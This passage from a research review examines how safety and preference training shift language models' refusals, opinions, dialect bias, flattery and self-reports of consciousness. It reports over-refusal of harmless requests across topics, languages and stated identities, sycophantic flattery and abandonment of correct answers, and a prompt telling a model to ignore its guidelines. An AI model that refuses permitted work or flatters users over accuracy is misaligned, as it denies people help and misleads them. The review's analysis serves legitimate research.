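The steering result tells us little about how the directions differ, because the models refused nearly everything at the reported strengths. The shared core is still a reason to test distant topics after refusal training, though the experiment did not test whether training affects this core in the same way as steering.

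### What false-refusal benchmarks measure

XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in 10 categories. Other benchmarks cover a single subject, such as computer security.

These tests can give very different results for the same model, so a false-refusal rate means little without a description of the prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found in *How I Aligned Your Model* that the 8-billion-parameter chat model Apertus refused 8 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, 83 percent of those in OR-Bench, and 0.3 percent of 750 harmless prompts about computer security.

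Some prompts labeled harmless are arguably harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues used a judge model that rated about 20 percent of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate on that benchmark is probably well above zero. Researchers also count refusals differently. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Kim and Kim also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers.

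### Medical questions

Refusal rates can vary widely within one subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model refused questions on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0 to 99.4 percent. On two sets of medical exam questions, refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as anatomy, physiology and how drugs act on receptors. When given descriptions of patients with rare diseases, the model refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease but answered many more cases of adult-onset autoimmune disease.

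The same model rarely refused conversations about mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations each. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about neurodegeneration, such as the mechanisms of Alzheimer's disease. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly about psychiatric medication or from users who wrote as clinicians. The other 18 models refused none. An average refusal rate for "medical questions" would therefore depend almost entirely on how many of them were about biology.

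This pattern would fit a safeguard against biological weapons that also blocks ordinary medical science, but neither study establishes the cause. Refusal training may not be responsible, because the refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* were empty responses with a refusal code, which look more like the output of an external filter than of a model trained to decline.

A developer who compares refusals before and after safety training can still attribute a change to the wrong cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports refusals before and after fine-tuning for tone, with no safety aim. On a test of medical exam questions with 14,000 responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 633 times before fine-tuning, 50 times after training for warmth, and 710 times after training for coldness. On trivia questions, the warm version refused more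 often than the original, 80 times instead of 18. Safety examples also have a tone, which may itself change refusals. To separate the effect of tone from that of the safety content, a developer needs a control model fine-tuned on ordinary answers in the same tone.

### Named groups and stated identities

Content moderators sometimes use language models to rewrite abusive posts in neutral language. The posts are toxic but the request is harmless, so refusing it counts as a false refusal. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task, using posts from three English collections. The models refused, or added moral commentary, in about 3 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

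For each kind of target, the researchers calculated a ratio:

R = (share of the refused posts about this target) / (share of all posts about this target)

This equals the refusal rate for that target divided by the overall refusal rate. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10 percent of all posts, it would refuse about 16 percent of those on nationality and 8 percent of those on gender. A moderation service built on that model would clean up abuse of foreigners less often than abuse of women.

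The models also refused highly toxic posts more often, and the ratios do not adjust for this, so some of the difference between groups may reflect how toxic the posts about them were. Im and colleagues also tested five of the models in other languages. Refusals were most frequent in Spanish, at over 40 percent for one model, and least frequent in Chinese. The posts came from different collections in each language, so these differences may not be due to language alone. The study tested only finished models, so it shows which groups the false refusals affect most but does not show that refusal training caused the difference.

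People also mention their own identity, or reveal it by how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, with an instruction to respond in one sentence. They used six versions of the prompt. In three, the user wrote in standard English and said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

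One model, Qwen 3, never refused. The other, Gemma 3, failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The number of evasions differed greatly between versions, each of which had about 2,200 prompts:

- Black identity stated: 630
- African American English: 116
- Standard English, no identity stated: 95
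- Singlish: 16

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity raises refusals and that dialect lowers them. The first conclusion holds for this model, at least for one identity. Changing the single word "White" to "Black" raised the estimated probability of a refusal by 7.5 points, although changing it to "Singaporean" lowered the probability by 1.8 points. The second conclusion holds only for Singlish. When no identity was stated, African American English produced slightly more evasions than standard English, so the large drop from 630 to 116 comes from leaving out the self-description.

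The link to refusal training is weaker still, because asking for the full prompt is a reasonable response to half a sentence and may have nothing to do with safety. Each version also used only one wording of the instruction, and wording can matter a lot. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models given personas tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74 percent of such prompts when asked to judge offensiveness. Wording made little difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

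Haq and Saldías also see weaker protection for dialect users, because answers to these users were slightly more negative about the subjects discussed. The scores differed from the comparison group's by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the requests was harmful, so this is weak evidence about protection.

### Languages: too many refusals and too few

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) made 4,900 English prompts by combining 50 sentence openings, such as "A [person] is known for...", with names of social groups. They then machine-translated the prompts into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

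Of the 169 refusals, 104 were on prompts about race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8 percent for "Black person", 11.8 percent for "Asian person" and 8.9 percent for "Jewish person". These look like shares of the 169 refusals, since they match 30, 20 and 15 refusals. If so, and if each group appeared once in each of the 50 openings, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person, or 60 percent, which is a much larger false-refusal problem than the paper describes.

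The refusals may also explain much of the gap between English and Swahili in stereotypes about race, which GPT-5.2 produced in 39.2 percent of English completions and 51.2 percent of Swahili ones. The paper's statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language. If the judge counted the 104 English refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts that the model answered was about 47 percent, and two-thirds of the gap would disappear.

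Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusals depend more on English words than on meaning. This fits the experiments on surface cues, but the study had no version of GPT-5.2 from before refusal training to compare. Native speakers also found errors in the translations, including some group names, so some Swahili prompts were not equivalent to the English ones. Refusing none of these prompts is the right result. The study did not test whether the model also answers harmful requests in Swahili, which would be a problem.

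In medicine, an OpenAI model showed the opposite pattern. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 answers to medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2.0 percent in Zulu. The two African languages had only 14 refusals between them, but those were nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals in the study. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. So the same group of speakers can get more false refusals on one task and fewer on another.

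Several studies tested harmful requests and found that protection is often weaker outside English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety training does not reliably transfer from English to other languages, especially in smaller models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) raises this as a fairness concern for speakers of languages with little training text.

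When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in such a language, its activations often still contain information that the request is harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested whether these failures occur because the model does not understand the request. It used a simple classifier, trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts by the model's activations, in 23 languages. In most of them, the classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, including in some where the model rarely refused.

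Neuwinger and colleagues have the best evidence on what happens when developers try to fix this, because they tested the same models before and after additional safety training. They took harmful English requests, replaced the harmful words with blanks, translated the result and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless words. They then trained chat models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, mixed with general instructions, and followed this with preference training using DPO. The table shows the results as percentages before and after training, measured on a separate set of requests.

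| Model | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Swahili | Harmless refused, average outside English | Harmful answered, average outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3 → 10.1 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 21.5 → 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 5.8 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 15.9 → 2.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 20.8 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 10.3 → 1.4 |

The training had its intended effect in all three models. Outside English, however, Olmo also went from too little protection to too many refusals. The change in its refusal rate was 45 points higher in Swahili than in English, and a developer who tested only English would have seen no problem. The rate rose by 35 to 43 points in Estonian, Hungarian and Korean. In one language, Olmo answered more harmful requests after the training than before.

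The harmful and harmless training prompts share a template, so they differ in only a few words. If a model has learned those words poorly in Swahili, it may fail to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and learn to refuse any prompt that uses the template. Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the result in Georgian, where Olmo refused no harmless prompts before or after training.

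Some of the refusals counted as false may have been justified. When people checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels. But even if the share was the same in Swahili and Olmo refused every prompt with a doubtful label, those prompts would account for only 35 of the 45 percentage points. The rise also appeared on a second set of test prompts, where the average rate in languages other than English went from 3.1 to 13.7 percent.

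Supervised fine-tuning raised false refusals, and DPO then lowered them. Llama's average false refusal rate outside English rose from 4.5 to 14.1 percent after fine-tuning and fell to 5.3 percent after DPO. Olmo's rose to 28.4 percent, and DPO removed only about a third of the increase.

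## Preference training: dialects, languages and national opinions

Comparing a base model with the finished one does not show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training caused a shift. Studies that also tested models between these two stages attribute most of the shifts in dialect performance, opinions and flattery to supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually changes a model less, although it can change it a lot if the preferred answers consistently differ from the rejected ones. Few of these studies separate safety examples from the rest of the training data, so their findings are mostly about assistant training as a whole.

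### Dialects of English

Ryan and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2024. They tested nine 7-billion-parameter models: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, both from 2023, and seven versions that developers made from them. Current models are far stronger, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

In the word-guessing test described earlier, fine-tuning Mistral helped most on American games and least on Indian ones. The order was the same for OpenChat, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on different data, which gained 36.3 points on American games, 27.9 on Nigerian games and 20.3 on Indian ones. Scores rose for every dialect, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point in the base models to as much as 17.1 points after fine-tuning.

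Preference training had a much smaller effect. DPO turned the first of these fine-tuned models into Zephyr, which performed significantly better on American games. Reinforcement learning turned OpenChat into Starling, with no significant change in performance on any dialect.

Ryan and colleagues also tested two Chinese models. Yi, which had only supervised fine-tuning, gained most on Indian English (7.4 points, against 4.0 on American and 2.4 on Nigerian), so American speakers do not always benefit most. Qwen improved when the test allowed 100 tokens per answer, and it did best on American games. Its score fell under the test's limit of 10 tokens because it had learned to explain its guesses and ran past the limit.

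A bigger problem with the dialect result is a floor effect. The base models got only about 5 percent (Llama 2) or 8 percent (Mistral) of the games right. A score that low mostly reflects a failure to do the task at all, and it leaves little room for a difference between dialects to show. As a rough model, suppose that

score(g) = f × u(g)

where f is how often the model makes a proper guess and u(g) is how often a proper guess is right for dialect g. After fine-tuning, Mistral's scores were roughly 37 percent for American, 28 for Nigerian and 23 for Indian games. If the base model understood the three dialects in the same proportions but rarely made a proper guess, its scores would have been about 10, 8 and 6 percent. Learning to play the game would then have widened a gap of 4 points to one of 14, with no change in how well the model understood anybody.

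The actual gap in the base models was closer to 1 point than 4, so this account doesn't fit perfectly, but differences of a few points are hard to interpret at such low scores. A better test would be to include a few solved games in the base model's prompt, which raises f without any training. Ryan and colleagues included one solved example in a question-answering test, but none in the dialect test.

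Users of the fine-tuned model get worse results with Indian English transcripts whether training created the weakness or uncovered it, so the floor effect matters only for identifying the cause. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to dialect, because the three groups produced different conversations and some groups may have given harder hints.

### Languages other than English

Ryan and colleagues ran two tests in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Swahili. In the first, the model chose among four answers to a question about a passage. No model got significantly worse in any language, and most improved. In the second, the model had to copy the answer out of the passage. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

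Counts of the fine-tuning examples support the earlier explanation that Tülu 2 gained from non-English data. Its data included 1,146,844 examples in English, 23,293 in Korean, 9,137 in Russian and 3,761 in Indonesian. Most of the non-English text came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. Zephyr's data had 1,458,969 examples in English but only 4 in Korean, 13 in Russian and 3 in Indonesian, apparently because its developers had filtered it more aggressively.

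Bengali also seems to fit. Tülu 2's data had only 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's had none, and on the copying test Tülu 2 lost 8.2 points in Bengali and Zephyr lost 9.7. But on the multiple-choice test, Tülu 2 improved in all nine languages, including Bengali. That test requires only a letter as an answer, so perhaps fine-tuning on English made Tülu 2 worse at writing Bengali but not at reading it.

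The data explanation is plausible, and Yi's results support it because its fine-tuning data was almost entirely Chinese and the model did not improve significantly in any of the nine languages. But Ryan and colleagues worked with models that other people had trained. To confirm the cause, someone would have to fine-tune the same base model twice, with and without the non-English examples.

### Answers to opinion surveys

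Ryan and colleagues next took 245 questions that pollsters had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people choosing them in each country. The measure of similarity was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then calculated

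Gap(c) = similarity(model, US) − similarity(model, country c)

The gap for Jordan grew from 0.3 points in Llama 2's base model to 4.5 in its chat version. The gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points, and Nigeria's went from −2.5 to 3.5. The gaps for Germany and Australia didn't change significantly. The other models showed similar trends, and every model in the main comparison went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans.

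This shift can happen without preference training. Yi, which had none, also moved toward American answers relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria. Its developer, 01.AI, is Chinese, so the developer's nationality doesn't determine the direction of the shift.

A change in the gap can be hard to interpret, because the measure also depends on how evenly a model spreads probability across the possible answers. One question asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Americans are divided, while 86 percent of Jordanians call it unacceptable. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of 25 percent would have a similarity of about 0.90 with the United States and 0.70 with Jordan, even though it favors no answer. Training that makes a model more or less decisive can therefore change which country's opinions its answers appear to match.

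In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight finished models, including GPT-5, with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked the models to state the percentage for each answer because raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They scored each comparison from 0 to 1. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the score was highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

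Even these scores should be compared with a baseline, since a country with middling opinions will be fairly close to almost any model. Liu and colleagues used the average of all the countries' answers. Chile's answers were further from the model's than from this average, so the model underrepresented Chile despite the high score. It also underrepresented Egypt and Myanmar, but matched the United States about as closely as the average did.

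Scores also varied with the language of the question. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the average score for China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised the score for Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. An English-only opinion test would therefore misrepresent what users in other countries see. This newer study shows that finished models still lean toward some countries, but it tested no base models, so it can't show whether safety training, or any training after the base model, is responsible.

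### When a biased reward model matters

If a reward model gives some countries higher scores than others, we might expect a language model trained on those scores to learn the same preference. Ryan and colleagues checked this with Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. It ranked the United States second, behind Morocco. For the countries included in two Gallup polls, its ranking correlated with American opinion at 0.93 in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023.

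The trained model did not share this ranking. Its own preferences, estimated from how probable it found each answer, stayed close to those of the base model and had little to do with the reward model's. The usual objective in RLHF suggests why:

Objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The average covers only the prompts used in training. If few of them ask about countries, the reward model's rating of Turkmenistan has little effect on the average. The second term also discourages changes that earn no reward.

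The same caution applies to dialect. Haq and Saldías cite earlier work in which reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on text in African American Language, and they conclude that preference training steers conversations toward White Mainstream English. The accuracy gap is a reason to test the trained model, but it doesn't establish that the model has changed.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled training that Ryan and colleagues lacked. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either of two public datasets, then applied preference training, and tested versions saved throughout. GPT-4o classified the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

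The fine-tuning data strongly affected the model's answers. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an OpenAI model, and about 72 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. The other dataset, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67 percent of its relevant answers were supportive. Training on it raised support by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, without intending to change their politics.

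After fine-tuning, preference training on standard data raised support on climate change by 20 points with PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changes almost nothing, but both increases are larger than the 15-point change from Alpaca that they treat as a clear effect. The changes on abortion and immigration were mostly smaller, which supports the claim that fine-tuning usually matters more, but not that preference training is harmless.

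They have a good explanation for the small changes. For each answer y, let h(y) be the log of how much more probable y has become since the start of preference training. DPO minimizes

Loss = −log σ(β [h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two answers counts. If both support immigration and one is merely clearer, the model learns to be clearer. In the standard datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs differed in style, tone or length and very little in stance.

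To test this, they made pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO moved the small Llama model 53 points toward supporting immigration. With the labels reversed, DPO moved it only partway toward opposition. PPO barely moved it in either case because of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and a smaller penalty allowed more drift. So a developer worried about a particular opinion or dialect can check how often it differs between the preferred and rejected answers. This check is worth doing on safety data because people who rank answers for harmlessness may consistently prefer one side of a moral question.

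### Stated and unstated prejudice about dialect

Preference training can also change what a model says about a group while leaving its treatment of the group as it was. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, presented models with tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. In one version of the test each pair of tweets had the same meaning, and the prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective t, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", the test calculates

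association(t) = average of log [P(t | African American English) / P(t | standard English)]

A positive number means the model connects the adjective more with African American English. All 12 models connected the dialect with mostly unflattering adjectives. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English.

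Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see what the feedback does. They rated the adjectives each model associated most with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference easily explained by chance.

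Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback "exacerbates the gap" between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points because the overt stereotypes improved. There is no good evidence here that the covert stereotypes got worse, though they may not have stayed the same either. Given the published averages and spreads, the true change could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.55. The comparison also rests on one pair of commercial models, which may differ in more than human feedback.

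A developer who tests only prompts that name the group may see a large improvement, stop testing, and miss the covert prejudice. This can happen even if training did not change the covert prejudice, in which case it is not a collateral shift.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) followed up by applying three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and repeating one of them on Mistral. This comes closer to testing safety training than most work on dialect does. The overall pattern of covert associations barely changed under any method, while overt associations were easier to change. The covert pattern also differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues had found. The base Llama 3 connected African American English with both very positive and very negative traits, and standard English with neutral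 ones.

DPO had a smaller effect when the model was first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. When Barnhart and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, the association scores for traits rose by 0.175 on average in tweets with matched meanings, which raises the ratio of probabilities by about 19 percent. With instruction fine-tuning first, the scores rose by 0.053, which raises the ratio by about 5 percent. They conclude that fine-tuning entrenches a model's existing biases. Preference data translated into African American English moved the scores somewhat more than a mixture of original and translated data, but the general pattern was the same.

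The size of the bias also depends on the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of equivalent tweets on a scale, either separately or in pairs, and reported more bias in pairs. A test that scores applicants one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias when a recruiter asks a model to compare two of them.

### Flattery

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because people who rank answers often prefer ones that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with published versions from each training stage. The table gives sycophancy scores, in percent, on three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it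 sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions when they ask for advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
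| Abandons correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Sides with user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters when advising | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Flatters when advising | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
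| Flatters when advising | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised flattery in advice by 27 to 35 points, but it also made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer. A single "sycophancy" score would combine this improvement with the increase in flattery.

These figures suggest that preference training is not responsible for most of the tendency to side with the user. They don't rule out some effect, because a model that already sides with the user 92 percent of the time has little room to get worse (a ceiling effect). The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

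Preference training might also cause flattery as a side effect of teaching good values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty and privacy, but also deception and violence. They picked pairs of answers from public preference datasets in which only one expressed the value, and always rewarded that one. They report that every value made the models more validating and sycophantic, while scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. The models also refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty or privacy, and less often after training on violence, deception or creativity, with a larger drop for creativity than for the other two.

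These comparisons don't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, because the models were also instructed in the prompt to express the value. In the finished chat models, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the intended value from about 3 to about 4 percent, while the instruction alone raised it to between 16 and 54 percent. Much of the extra validation may therefore come from the instruction. The test also measured validating language, which a model can use without agreeing with something false.

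Training a model to emphasize a value doesn't always make it more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models emphasize or suppress 20 randomly chosen values, then measured sycophancy as how often they agreed with users when they shouldn't. Emphasizing "self-expression" led to more sycophancy than suppressing it, but the reverse was true for "realistic expectations" and "intellectual objectivity". In a set of 20 values picked because the researchers expected them to be linked to sycophancy, emphasizing 19 of them raised it above the level of a neutrally trained model. The effect depended on whether the grading instructions for a value rewarded or penalized agreement.

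## Training models to deny consciousness: effects on views of animals and religion

Many developers train chatbots to say they are not conscious. The opening example, about views of animals and God, comes from two papers that Kim and colleagues published in March and July 2026. Their experiments show that a model's refusal mechanism affects its answers about animals. They don't show that teaching a model to deny its own consciousness lowers the ratings in those answers, and some results are evidence against that explanation.

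### Why developers discourage claims of consciousness

In 2022, a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, the company's chatbot, said it was deeply afraid of being switched off. Kim and colleagues give three reasons for preventing such claims: they can reinforce delusions in some users, make people easier to manipulate, and lead them to trust a chatbot too much.

The denials enter late in training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for the phrase "as an AI language model". The phrase appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in web text similar to the pretraining data, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the fine-tuning examples. The finished 1-billion-parameter model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When prompted to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19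 of 25. So the training had taught the model how to answer one kind of question without giving it a consistent account of itself.

Not every developer wants its models to deny being conscious. Šekrst notes that Anthropic, in the constitution that describes how its models should behave, asks them to remain uncertain about it. Models also differ widely in how often they deny it. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models to describe what their thinking had been like during a creative writing task. They responded with denials in 18 percent of 4,595 conversations, but the rate was 85 percent for GPT-5.1 and 100 percent for Kimi K2.5. The questionnaire mentioned research on introspection in language models, which may have discouraged denials, so the rates could be higher in ordinary conversations.

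### Ratings with and without refusal

Kim and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have, with questions such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" Other questions covered the model's own mind, belief in God, and 13 supernatural subjects such as ghosts and astrology. They asked each question 100 times. For comparison, they used a 2023 online survey in which 500 Americans answered the questions about animals, chatbots, technology and natural objects. The researchers then switched off refusal inside each model, as a stand-in for a model without safety training, and repeated the questions.

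The models gave animals an average rating of 4.04 with safety training and 5.59 without refusal, compared with a human average of 6.25. Without refusal, the rating for human minds also rose, from 7.00 to 7.57, but the increase was not statistically significant. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on what the main text describes as a scale from 1 to 6, and belief in the supernatural rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores on two tests of reasoning about other people's mental states did not change significantly.

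The table shows the July results for each model before and after the researchers switched off refusal. The pooled figures differ slightly from the averages of the three rows.

| | Animals | Chatbots | Technology | Natural objects | Humans | Own consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.23 → 6.63 | 5.65 → 6.41 | 4.84 → 5.78 | 5.73 → 6.52 | 6.91 → 7.27 | 5.34 → 6.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.02 → 5.99 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 6.64 → 7.96 | 1.88 → 7.56 |
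| Gemma 2 9B | 2.92 → 4.12 | 0.83 → 2.16 | 0.01 → 1.25 | 0.41 → 1.61 | 7.72 → 7.77 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| Pooled | 4.04 → 5.59 | 2.41 → 4.39 | 1.88 → 3.66 | 2.26 → 4.33 | 7.00 → 7.57 | 2.31 → 4.61 |
| Human respondents | 6.25 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 2.36 | not asked | not asked |

Only the two Gemma models rated animals much lower than the human respondents did. Llama's rating was 6.23 with its safety training intact, almost exactly the human average. The claim that safety training makes models underrate animals therefore depends on two models from one developer.

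The average for technology is even more misleading. At 1.88, it nearly matches the human average of 1.86, but none of the three models resembled the respondents. Llama rated technology 4.84, and the larger Gemma rated it 0.01.

Switching off refusal brought the average ratings closer to the human averages only for animals. The average ratings for chatbots, technology and natural objects were already within 0.2 points of the human averages, and switching off refusal raised them to about 2 points above those averages.

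### The angle between safety and mind attribution

Kim and colleagues also looked for the connection inside Llama, the only model for which they had a version from before instruction tuning. They compared two directions in its activations. One points from complying with harmful requests toward refusing them, and the other from denying that things such as robots and animals have minds toward affirming it. The average angle between the two was 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees in the instruction-tuned model.

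The cosine of the angle between the direction for affirming a mind and the refusal direction went from about −0.17 in the base model to about −0.34 in the finished model. A step toward affirming a mind therefore moved the base model's activation slightly away from refusal, and the finished model's about twice as far. Kim and colleagues conclude that the finished model represents attributing a mind as if it were complying with a harmful request. The direction for reasoning correctly about people's mental states stayed at 86 degrees from the refusal direction.

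The angle might have changed because of the subjects, since developers may train models to be careful when they discuss robots or chatbots. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo test that kept the same subjects but asked about physical or functional properties instead of minds, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The direction derived from these questions did not move significantly relative to the refusal direction (the cosine changed by +0.036, compared with −0.173 for minds).

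This is good evidence that something specific to mental states changed during Llama's training. However, a second control in the March paper makes the change look less exceptional. Kim and colleagues also measured a direction based on statements about general topics, unrelated to minds, and it moved by +0.117. That shift went the opposite way but was two-thirds the size of the main one, so shifts that large can evidently occur for reasons unrelated to minds.

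The researchers measured the angle in Llama but not in either Gemma model, so they haven't shown that a larger rotation goes with a larger change in answers. Llama was also the model whose answers changed least. Its rating of animals rose by only 0.40 points without refusal, while the smaller Gemma's rose by 2.97. And the change in Llama's angle reflects all of its training after the base model, not just safety training.

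### Whether denying consciousness causes the shift

A model whose refusal is switched off after training still differs from one never trained for safety, because all the other effects of its training remain, possibly including the denial of consciousness itself. Gemma 2 9B rated its own consciousness at 0.00 before the intervention and 0.15 after it, yet its rating of animals rose by 1.20 points. A renewed belief in its own consciousness therefore can't explain the change in this model. But its rating of itself as an agent rose from 0.05 to 3.37, so some other aspect of its self-description could still play a part.

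The refusal mechanism also seems to have little to do with consciousness. Most of the 260 harmful requests used to study it concerned acts such as cyberattacks, and only 6 presupposed that an AI had any human-like qualities. In March, Kim and colleagues concluded from this that lower mind attribution is an unintended result of training against malicious use. The July paper instead emphasizes training that stops models from claiming to have minds. These explanations call for different remedies, because a developer who stopped training models to deny having minds would still need to train them to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

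A better comparison would use real models from before and after training. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, compared 67 such pairs using a questionnaire on the models' own inner lives. They expected training to reduce agreement with "unsafe" statements, such as those about distress or loss of control, but agreement rose by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes in individual models ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. Agreement with statements about warmth and meaning rose by 0.20, with increases in 62 of the 67 pairs.

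If safety training generally suppressed models' claims about their own minds, we would expect the first of those averages to fall. But the questionnaire did not ask about animals or God. Base models also answered in a different format from the finished models, so part of each change may come from the format.

A general rise in agreement is another possible explanation. A model that can no longer refuse may simply become more willing to say yes or choose a high number. Ratings for human minds are a natural check, and they rose less than the others, but they also started closer to the top of the scale. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining distance to 10 that each rating covered:

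share = (rating after − rating before) / (10 − rating before)

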